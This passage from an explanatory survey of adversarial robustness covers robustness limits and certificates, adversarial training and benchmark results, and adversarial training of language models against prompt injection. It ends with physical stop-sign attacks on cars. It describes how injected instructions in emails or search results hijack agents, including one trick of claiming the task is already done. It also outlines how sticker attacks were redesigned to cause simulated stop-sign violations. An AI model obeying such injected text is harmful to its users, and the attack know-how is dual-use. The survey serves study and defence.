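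The limit applies only to classifiers that make errors. When Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, well suited to spheres, on unlimited examples, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) presents a method that is almost perfect on this task, even under attack, with a modest amount of data. Accuracy and robustness improve together here, whereas in the task of Tsipras and colleagues one improves at the expense of the other. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the bound to other distributions, including elongated bell curves.

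Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit that applies even to perfect classifiers. They treat an image as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value, each running from 0 to 1. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where U = 1 means that its images are spread evenly. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε with a probability of at least

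1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

This form comes from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a misprint in the original. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is over 99%. For a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, a budget of ε = 1 allows a shift of just 0.01 in every pixel.

The proof is similar to the one for spheres. The part of the cube that the classifier assigns to other classes fills at least half the volume. Extending that part by ε in every direction covers nearly the whole cube, so only images in the small remainder are safe. The limit can be avoided only if a class's images are packed densely into that remainder, which requires an enormous U.

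### Why the geometric limits may not apply to natural images

Human vision is one reason to doubt that this limit applies to natural images. The theorem covers every way of dividing up the cube, including the way a person would label the pictures. If natural images met its assumptions with a small U, tiny changes would alter a person's answer for almost every photograph, and everyday experience suggests that they don't. Most points in the cube also look like static, which a person would decline to label. Shafahi and colleagues recognise that a "don't know" answer is a way around the limit, though an attacker could still push images into that category.

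The comparison with people has two weaknesses. Nobody can run a gradient search on a person's visual system, so it is uncertain how well that system resists the worst small changes to an image. Tsipras and colleagues also note that people score below models on some benchmarks, so human vision is evidence that robustness is possible at human accuracy, which may be lower than a designer wants.

The structure of images is a stronger objection, because researchers can measure it. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so real images occupy a tiny part of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate this by enlarging handwritten digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. This raises the number of dimensions, but the fundamental limit on robustness stays the same relative to image size. They conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is ill-posed,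 since the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that real classes occupy by fitting a box around each one. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, the average box had a volume of about e^(−80,000), so U is at least e^(80,000). At the largest of their typical attack sizes, the exponential term in the formula is only about e^(−9), so the guaranteed probability is far below zero and the theorem gives no information. The estimate is rough because they had only a few hundred photographs per class and made more by flipping, cropping and filtering them. But the exponent would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the bound to be useful.

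Attacks nevertheless became easier as resolution rose. As images grew from 64 to 400 pixels per side, the mean squared change needed to fool a model on 90% of the seed photographs fell tenfold for one undefended classifier and thirtyfold for one adversarially trained network. The concentration theorems don't explain this drop, and the researchers leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks causes it.

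Earlier measurements support the same conclusion. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the limits on robustness that concentration implies for standard image datasets, and in most settings the best trained models fell far short of them. But that gap may overstate the room for improvement. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that such estimates ignore the labels, so they allow for errors where no realistic classifier would make them.

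### How many parameters a smooth model needs

A classifier that resists small changes must have an output that varies slowly near the data. The Lipschitz constant L measures the steepest variation anywhere. If the input moves a distance s, the output changes by at most L × s. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower limit on L for models that fit their training data very closely. For n training examples with d values each, and a model with P parameters, L must be at least of the order of

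√(nd/P),

leaving out logarithmic factors.

The proof assumes that the labels contain some random noise and that the model fits them more closely than the true pattern does, so it must have memorised some of the noise. The proof also assumes isoperimetry, a form of concentration in which any slowly varying function takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs. Such a function can hardly match random variation in the labels, and the chance that a given function does so shrinks exponentially with nd/L². A model with more parameters can represent more functions, so it is more likely that one of them fits. For a smooth function to fit the noisy labels this closely, P must be roughly as large as nd.

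Fitting n labels without regard to smoothness takes only about n parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so the law suggests about 150 million parameters for a smooth fit, instead of 50,000. For 1.28 million colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, it suggests about 190 billion. These figures are crude because real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values, which would reduce the effective d.

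*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* proves a version of the law without the isoperimetry assumption. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers further cases, such as models with several outputs and training examples that depend on one another. It also states the constants explicitly, including a factor of 1/512. The law is therefore better evidence of how the required size grows than of how large any particular network must be.

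The law allows a network that memorises noise to be smooth, but only if it has enough parameters. A network with enough parameters may still be steep, and the theorem does not cover networks that do not memorise noise. L may also be large because the network is steep in regions where no real input occurs.

No one has proved in general that robust models are impossible for natural tasks such as recognising objects or speech. The limits that apply to every classifier depend on overlapping classes, unavoidable errors or widely spread data. The image measurements give no sign that any of these rules out a robust classifier at the usual perturbation budgets. Still, *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes robustness for large modern systems as "far from reach", and the theory of provable guarantees as even further behind.

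### What a certificate covers

Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote among noisy copies of an input, shows what theorists can guarantee today. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the standard certificate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each value, pA the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The vote cannot change as long as the attacker's change has an L2 size below

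R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input. When the attacker moves the input a short distance, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote can't shift much. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the two labels and the attacker moves straight towards it. A move of size s then lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by s/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by the same amount, and the two values are equal when s = R. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so the method works on large models.

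With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is about 0.64. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of size 0.64 spread evenly over all of them alters each by 0.0017, less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps. The same change applied to a single colour value is not enough to turn it from 0 to 1.

More noise would increase R if the votes stayed the same, but it also hides the picture, so pA tends to fall. The number of copies also limits R, because the defender has to estimate pA by sampling. Even if 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the certified radius for σ = 0.5 at 99.9% confidence is only about 1.9, or one and a quarter brightness steps per value.

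The certificate guarantees that the label will stay the same, which is useful only if the label was right to begin with. It applies to one input and one kind of change. Researchers have developed separate certificates for patches, but neither kind covers a patch larger than the certified size, a rotated photograph or a rewritten program.

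## How hardened models fare in benchmark tests

Most hardened models have no certificate, so researchers can only estimate their robustness by attacking them. The reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, which a stronger attack may lower.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adjusts a network's weights to keep its average error small even after an attacker has altered each training input. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this goal as a minimum over a maximum:

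min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change to the image, L for the error and E for the average over the training data. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the error, and the designer chooses θ to minimise that worst-case error.

For a deep network, the inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so training approximates it with the same kind of gradient search that attackers use. Bartoldson and colleagues allow each pixel value to change by up to 8/255, or eight brightness steps, and search as follows:

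1. Start from a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient.
3. Move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the error.
4. Wherever the total change now exceeds 8/255, cut it back to 8/255.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the search has taken ten steps.

Suppose the random start raises one pixel value by 5/255 and the gradient stays positive. The next two steps increase the change to 7/255 and then 9/255, which the search cuts back to 8/255. If the gradient later turns negative, the next step reduces the change to 6/255.

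The training procedure then updates the weights so that the network is more likely to label the altered image correctly. Because the network has changed, the next batch of images needs a new search. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Robust training also needs far more data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but their best model was trained on 500 million samples, about seven-eighths of them made by an image generator.

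### Why claims of robustness kept failing

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers ordinary accuracy, so researchers have proposed many alternatives. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine of them in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They found that seven relied on hiding the gradient, and they broke six of these completely and one partially. Some defences changed the input at random so that the gradient changed each time, but an attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

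By 2020, researchers who proposed a defence were expected to test it with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that such tests were not enough. They circumvented thirteen defences, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks by their own designers. No single attack worked on all thirteen, and designers have little reason to keep looking once their first few attacks fail.

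In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues try to make results comparable by testing every model with AutoAttack, a strong attack that combines four different searches. They accept only models that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation while classifying. They explain that defences which break these rules often only obstruct gradient searches, unless they come with a proof.

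The standard attack defeated several published defences. A late-2020 copy of the RobustBench ranking lists four with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35% on CIFAR-10, although all four classify at least 89% of ordinary images correctly. Designers can tune a defence to pass a fixed test, so Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit better attacks and aim to report the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

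### The best scores so far

These are the highest robust accuracies in RobustBench's tables for L∞ attacks, alongside its undefended reference models.

| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Best hardened model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Undefended model | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Best hardened model | 78.62% | 59.68% |
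| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Undefended model | 76.52% | 0.00% |

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and its test allows only half as much change per pixel as the CIFAR-10 test. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy from zero to well over 50%, but an attacker limited to barely visible changes still defeats the best CIFAR-10 model on more than a quarter of the images.

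Progress in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has slowed. The adversarially trained network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 reaches 44.04%. The best entry in late 2020 reached 65.87%, and the current record, set in 2024, is 73.71%.

The undefended model in the ImageNet rows is a much smaller and older network, which is why hardening appears to improve clean accuracy there. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 hardened models from RobustBench with better-chosen ordinary ones. Where he could find the clean accuracy of the same network without hardening, the hardened version was worse by an average of 7.92 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. The ten most robust models trailed the best ordinary classifier of any design by 5.85 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.06 on ImageNet. The second comparison also reflects differences in size, design and training data, so the first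 is the better estimate of how much hardening itself lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel reports a robust accuracy of 75.28% for one CIFAR-10 model, which would be a record, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10%.

A classifier that resists small pixel changes may not resist other kinds of change. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an undefended classifier got 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images right in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case, and they note that adversarial training helps on average across their full set of distortions.

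### A predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger models and more data would solve the problem. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted formulas to the results. For synthetic images as good as real ones, two of their three formulas reduce to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the error under attack, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the training runs. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, so the formula predicts that no amount of scaling would take this method much further.

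The formulas were useful at the scale of the experiments. They indicated that the previous record-holder was too large for its training budget, and a network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one point. The ceiling is much less certain. Reaching it would take an estimated 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is roughly a billion times the computation used for the study's best models, and a curve fitted to small runs could easily be wrong at that scale. It is safer to conclude that more computation alone will not bring robust accuracy close to 100%, because that follows from the slow improvement measured in the experiments.

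The researchers then looked for a reason why some errors might be unavoidable. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack, and three of the researchers tried to label those altered images themselves. Assuming they would have correctly labelled every image the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

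The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid because the original label no longer fitted what people saw. For about 39% of these, the model and most of the human viewers gave the same wrong answer. An altered picture of a horse, for example, might look like some other animal. Even changes limited to eight brightness steps can therefore alter what such a tiny picture shows, and the benchmark then counts a sensible answer as an error. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for humans rises to 96.46%.

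The human figure comes from only three people, all of whom worked on the study. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack was designed to fool the network, not the viewers. The close match between 90.46% and the ceiling may be partly luck. But the invalid images are good evidence that a perfect score on this benchmark would be the wrong target.

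If robust models sometimes make the same mistakes as people, they might have learned to see as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* with 1,008 artificial images, each designed so that two robust ImageNet classifiers would confidently disagree about it. For example, one might prefer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

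On images built to make it disagree with another classifier, each of the four classifiers predicted a person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of other participants predicted it at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' scores are weaker evidence against them than they seem, because exactly one of the two classifiers matches the person on each image, so the average over all four has to be 50%. The experiment could still have shown that one model was much closer to people than the rest, but it didn't.

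A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images. These models agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust models therefore still differ from people in ways that a limit on perturbation size doesn't measure, and an attacker who can submit any image can look for those differences.

### Changes to the network itself

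A different arrangement of layers might make a network more robust without changing how it is trained. Researchers have looked for such arrangements by hand and with robust architecture search, in which a program tests many arrangements and keeps those that do best under attack.

The gains at the top of the rankings have been small. Bartoldson and colleagues report that one redesigned version of WideResNet, the standard network for the CIFAR-10 benchmark, raised the record from 70.69% to 71.07%. They then beat that record using an unmodified WideResNet with a better training plan and more computation. The ten best CIFAR-10 entries in RobustBench all use a WideResNet, whether standard, modified or combined with another network.

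On ImageNet, the same research team trained two large networks of nearly equal size but very different design. Swin-L, a transformer, has a robust accuracy of 59.56%, and ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, has 58.48%. More training data can make a much bigger difference. On CIFAR-10, one team's WideResNet had a robust accuracy of 65.87% when trained with extra images and 57.14% without them.

Add-on components can help weaker models more. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that one raised a small adversarially trained network's accuracy under a combination of attacks by 4.99%, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. The result comes from the component's own designers, and it isn't clear that a model as large and well trained as the record-holders would see the same gain.

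Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a more ambitious redesign in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024). Their classifier processes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and takes predictions from many of the network's layers, not just the last. It combines them in a way meant to stop a few fooled layers from deciding the result. The approach is plausible, since a change that fools one layer at one resolution may not fool the others. The classifier scored well in its first tests, and the changes needed to fool it often looked to people like the attacker's chosen class.

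Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues re-evaluated the design later that year in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* and found that its random noise and its method of combining predictions had hidden the gradient. When they used known techniques to recover a useful gradient, most of the reported robustness disappeared. Athalye and colleagues had described the same problem six years earlier. The design's randomness is one of the features that RobustBench's entry rules exclude.

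Certified patch defences avoid this uncertainty. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) protects an existing classifier against a sticker-like patch that may contain anything and sit anywhere in the picture. The defender chooses a maximum patch size and prepares a set of masks, each blanking out part of the picture. The masks are arranged so that at least one completely covers any patch up to that size.

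The system classifies the picture once under each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they disagree, it takes each mask that produced a minority answer and adds every possible second mask in turn. It accepts a minority answer only if no second mask changes it. If no minority answer passes, it returns the majority answer.

The proof requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, the classifier still gives the correct label when a mask covers the patch, and adding a second mask doesn't change that label. The classifier can give a wrong label only when the first mask leaves some of the patch visible. That label fails the check when the system adds second masks, because one of them covers the patch and restores the correct label. The system therefore always ends with the correct label.

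On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues guaranteed the right answer for 62.1% of pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the image, with 83.9% accuracy on unpatched pictures. Such a patch is about 32 pixels wide in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A larger patch needs larger masks, and two large masks can hide the object the classifier has to recognise. Even a small sticker can exceed the certified size if the attacker holds it closer to the camera.

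### Training language models to resist injected instructions

Defences for language models have often failed against adaptive attacks, as image defences did before them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, in which users try to get answers that the developer has trained the model to refuse. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using gradient search, reinforcement learning, random search and human ingenuity. According to *AutoPI* (2026), the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *AutoPI* also cites a second evaluation, in which adaptive white-box attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight agent defences tested.

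Prompt injection is harder to train against than jailbreaks in one respect. A model can stop a jailbreak by refusing the request, but an agent that finds an injected instruction in an email usually still needs the rest of the email to do its user's task. Filters have the same problem. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, notes that the detection tool PromptGuard discards suspicious content, which may include information the agent needs.

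Developers now use a form of adversarial training in which another language model performs the inner search. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained such an attacker. In each round, the attacker may edit one piece of untrusted content, such as a search result or the body of an email. It can test drafts on the defending model before it submits a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the defender follows the injected instructions, and the defender earns one if it resists them and completes its original task. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded behaviour more likely in both models.

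OpenAI then used the trained attacker to generate training material for its model GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues report these results:

- In a simulated attack exercise that they had kept out of training, the attacker succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6.
- On harder sets of attacks and tasks that they had also kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time.
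- GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a collection that people had written for a 2025 competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error.

These results show substantial improvements on earlier OpenAI models, but they come from the developer. The attacker in the first test had also supplied the training attacks, so GPT-5.6 had already been trained against its style. But the test left out the safeguards that surround the model in a product, which might have stopped some of the successful attacks. The perfect score is the least informative of the three results because the people who wrote those attacks had never seen GPT-5.6 and could not adapt their attacks to it.

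Independent tests of other models found much higher attack success rates. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that needs only about ten queries per task and can apply what it has learned to new models. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, it succeeded 86.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models date from 2025, so comparing their results with those for GPT-5.6 can't establish which company's model is safer. But the results show that capable commercial models remained easy to hijack in few attempts.

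### When a larger collection of attacks gives a weaker defence

In November 2026, Zorz reported that agents trained on a larger collection of injection attacks were easier to hijack. The experiment comes from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used two existing attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small language models on 560 practice tasks. Against one of the models, Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

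He and colleagues trained copies of each model on each collection, using two methods. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate recorded examples of correct behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it acts on its own and is rewarded for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. They then ran three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks and recorded the success rate of the best one. They also measured how many ordinary tasks each model could still complete when not under attack.

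| Model and training method | Hijacked, RL-Hammer data | Hijacked, PISmith data | Ordinary tasks completed, RL-Hammer data | Ordinary tasks completed, PISmith data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 15.5% | 16.5% |

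Before this training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks and Llama-8B completed 40.2%. Supervised training gave the lowest hijacking rates but left Llama-8B unable to do most of its work.

The larger collection gave the worse defence in three of the four rows, but the difference was large only in the first, with 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other rows differ by one or two tasks out of 40, which could easily be chance. Zorz adds that the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates are higher than they would be on a random selection. The experiment shows that the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how useful they will be for training. It doesn't show that adding attacks to a collection makes a model weaker, because the collections came from different generators and differed in more than size.

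He and colleagues suspect that both generators found a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and kept rewording them. To check, they had a language model describe the strategy behind each attack, then measured how well the strategies found so far explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. For both generators, this measure stopped rising early, although the number of successful attacks kept growing. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI had a similar problem in their early experiments. An attacker that faced a single defender often converged on a narrow class of attacks, so they trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses.

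PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues propose, rewards the attack generator for successful attacks that use a new strategy. It also trains the defender to check whether each action serves the user's request. Zorz reports that ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against the two small models trained this way. Attackers who could rewrite their injection about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. After the training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%. These are good results for small models, but the rewriting attacks also relied on a small language model, and a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

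### Why a low success rate is not a security boundary

In computer security, a boundary is a rule that holds however often someone tries to break it. For example, an agent whose account has no permission to send email can't forward a message, whatever text it reads. A model that resists 99% of prompt injections doesn't provide a boundary, because an attacker can keep trying until one works.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

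1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At a success rate of 4%, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 17 attempts. To keep the risk over 100 attempts down to 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.01%.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the defender or the attacker. If the 250 rewrites in PIPETTE's test had each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the attackers would have broken about 71% of the tasks. They broke at most 10%, so almost every wording evidently fails on some tasks. But attackers can also learn from their failures. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker who saw the result of each attempt and revised the next one succeeded more often than an attacker who made the same number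 of separate attempts.

An attacker may not care which agents they hijack. If they send an email containing a prompt injection to 100,000 agents and the average success rate is 1%, they can expect to hijack about 1,000, whether or not the outcomes are independent. A provider might block the sender after repeated failures, but that protection comes from the surrounding system, not the model's training.

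Benchmarks are also too small to show that a model's failure rate is as low as it needs to be. If a model resists all of 40 independent attacks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 7% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 attacks with no successes, and the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

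## Tests on physical objects and commercial products

In benchmark tests, researchers give the altered image directly to the model. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can alter only the sign, which the car's camera then photographs from changing distances and angles. The software combines what it detects in many pictures before the car brakes or drives on. An attack can fail at any of these steps.

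### From pixels to stickers

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed the best-known physical attack, a set of black and white stickers that made a classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. They had to overcome several obstacles that digital attacks do not face:

- Printers cannot reproduce every colour exactly.
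- A camera may not register changes as small as those in digital attacks.
- The attacker can alter the sign but not the background.
- Distance, viewing angle and lighting change as the car moves.

Their method searches for one pattern that works across many photographs of the sign. It minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ].

δ is the change in colour, and the mask M confines it to sticker-shaped areas of the sign. The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets that term's weight. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. J is the classifier's error measured against y*, the label the attacker wants, and E averages it over photographs xᵢ taken under different conditions. Tᵢ rotates and scales the pattern to match the sign in each photograph.

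The stickers worked from all 15 positions tested, between 5 and 40 feet from the sign. The researchers then mounted a smartphone on a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame of the video. The classifier reported a 45 mph limit in 84.8% of these frames. Changes in distance and angle therefore offer little protection against an attacker who has planned for them.

The test also gave the attacker large advantages. Eykholt and colleagues built the classifier themselves, knew its weights, and cropped the sign out of each frame by hand. With a more random crop, about 70% of images still produced the false speed limit and 90% produced some wrong label. No car acted on any of these outputs. Yet a later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), states that the sign "can confuse an autonomous vehicle from any distance and viewpoint".

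A car's software also has to find the sign in the scene, which is the job of an object detector. Other researchers soon objected, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), that the stickers fooled only classifiers. By the end of that year, Eykholt and colleagues had adapted their method to fool the detector YOLO. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which recounts the dispute, proposes putting a pattern of dots on the camera instead of altering the sign.

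### From a missed detection to a missed stop

A car can still stop at a stop sign that its detector misses in some frames, because driving software usually includes a tracker, which remembers objects from one frame to the next. With the settings in Baidu's Apollo driving software, the tracker adds an object after four consecutive detections and drops it only after six consecutive misses. If an attack has a 60% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, independently of the other frames, its chance of hiding the sign in any particular six consecutive frames is 0.6⁶, or about 5%.

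Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks on stop signs get past this stage. They printed full-size signs using three published attacks, by the teams of Eykholt, Zhao and Jia. They filmed the signs from the roadside, from 4 to 45 metres away, and measured how often four well-known detectors found each one. They then fed these detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner, and speed and steering controls. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, the simulated car never ran a stop sign, even though one attack had a success rate of 71.2% against its detector.

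That 71.2% is an average over all distances, including those beyond 20 metres, where the detector never found even the unaltered sign. The same calculation gives the unaltered sign a "success rate" of about 66%, so most of the attack's score was not due to the attack. Between 5 and 10 metres, the detector still found the attacked sign 90% of the time.

An attack can cause a violation only if it works before the car is too close to the sign to stop. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one of the attacks, the car still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so it was already tracking the sign when it had to brake.

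Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks to concentrate on the distances that matter. They also corrected an error by earlier researchers, who had trained their patterns on all sign sizes equally often. A sign's size in the picture, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car at constant speed records many frames with a small sign and few with a large one. The new versions therefore used each size in proportion to 1/s².

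| Attack and detector | Speed | Runs with a violation, original attack | Runs with a violation, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| Jia, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| Jia, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| Jia, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| Jia, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| Jia, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Each row covers ten runs, and the 10% result needed a further adjustment to the attack. Higher speeds favour the attacker because a faster car has to recognise the sign from further away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide.

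The finding that the original attacks caused no violations also depends on the simulator's settings. With a different tracker setting and gentler braking, one of them caused violations in half the runs. Another published attack, a patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from a detector, led to collisions with the pedestrian in an average of 47% of simulated runs without any redesign, and the redesigned version raised this to 82%. Tracking and planning therefore do not necessarily make such attacks harmless, though the same patterns might not work on a commercial car, because these attacks targeted known, publicly available detectors.

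General claims about attacks on whole autonomous vehicles rest on a small number of studies. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which an attacker alters the vehicle's surroundings and the vehicle as a whole then fails to meet its safety or functional requirements. The researchers' database search returned 9,748 papers, which they cut to 1,125 by place of publication. They ended with 21 after three reviewers had assessed the candidates and followed up references. The ratio of 21 to 9,748 doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, because it depends on how broad the search terms were.

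### Sign recognition in commercial cars

Carmakers don't publish their models, so researchers have to test a commercial system in the car itself. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* and presented it at a security conference in February 2025. Most of the team also worked on the simulation study. They borrowed or rented four cars of different brands, all from the 2023 or 2024 model years. One recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both.

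The researchers could not see inside these systems, so they relied on transfer. They rebuilt the same three attacks, because none of the original teams had published its code, and computed the patterns on two publicly available detectors. With five pairings of car and sign, this made 30 combinations, and they ran each one three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Every car displayed the ordinary signs correctly.

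| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful combinations involved the stop-sign function of the same car, and both worked in all three runs. The other 28 never worked. The attack with the best published record failed on every car, so transfer rates between academic models are a poor guide to results on a product. The error can also go the other way, since the Eykholt attack was more reliable against this one car than its original results would suggest. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

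Overall, the attack succeeded in 6.67% of the combinations that the researchers chose to test. This shows that it is feasible against at least one car on sale, but the rate does not measure how often people attack road signs or how likely a driver is to encounter a successful attack.

The tests leave considerable uncertainty even about whether the attacks are feasible. At the 95% confidence level, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with a rate as high as 63%. The team drove on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons at 5 mph. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so the cameras had more time than usual to detect the sign, and the attacks might do better on a real street. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the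 sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

### What sign memory changes

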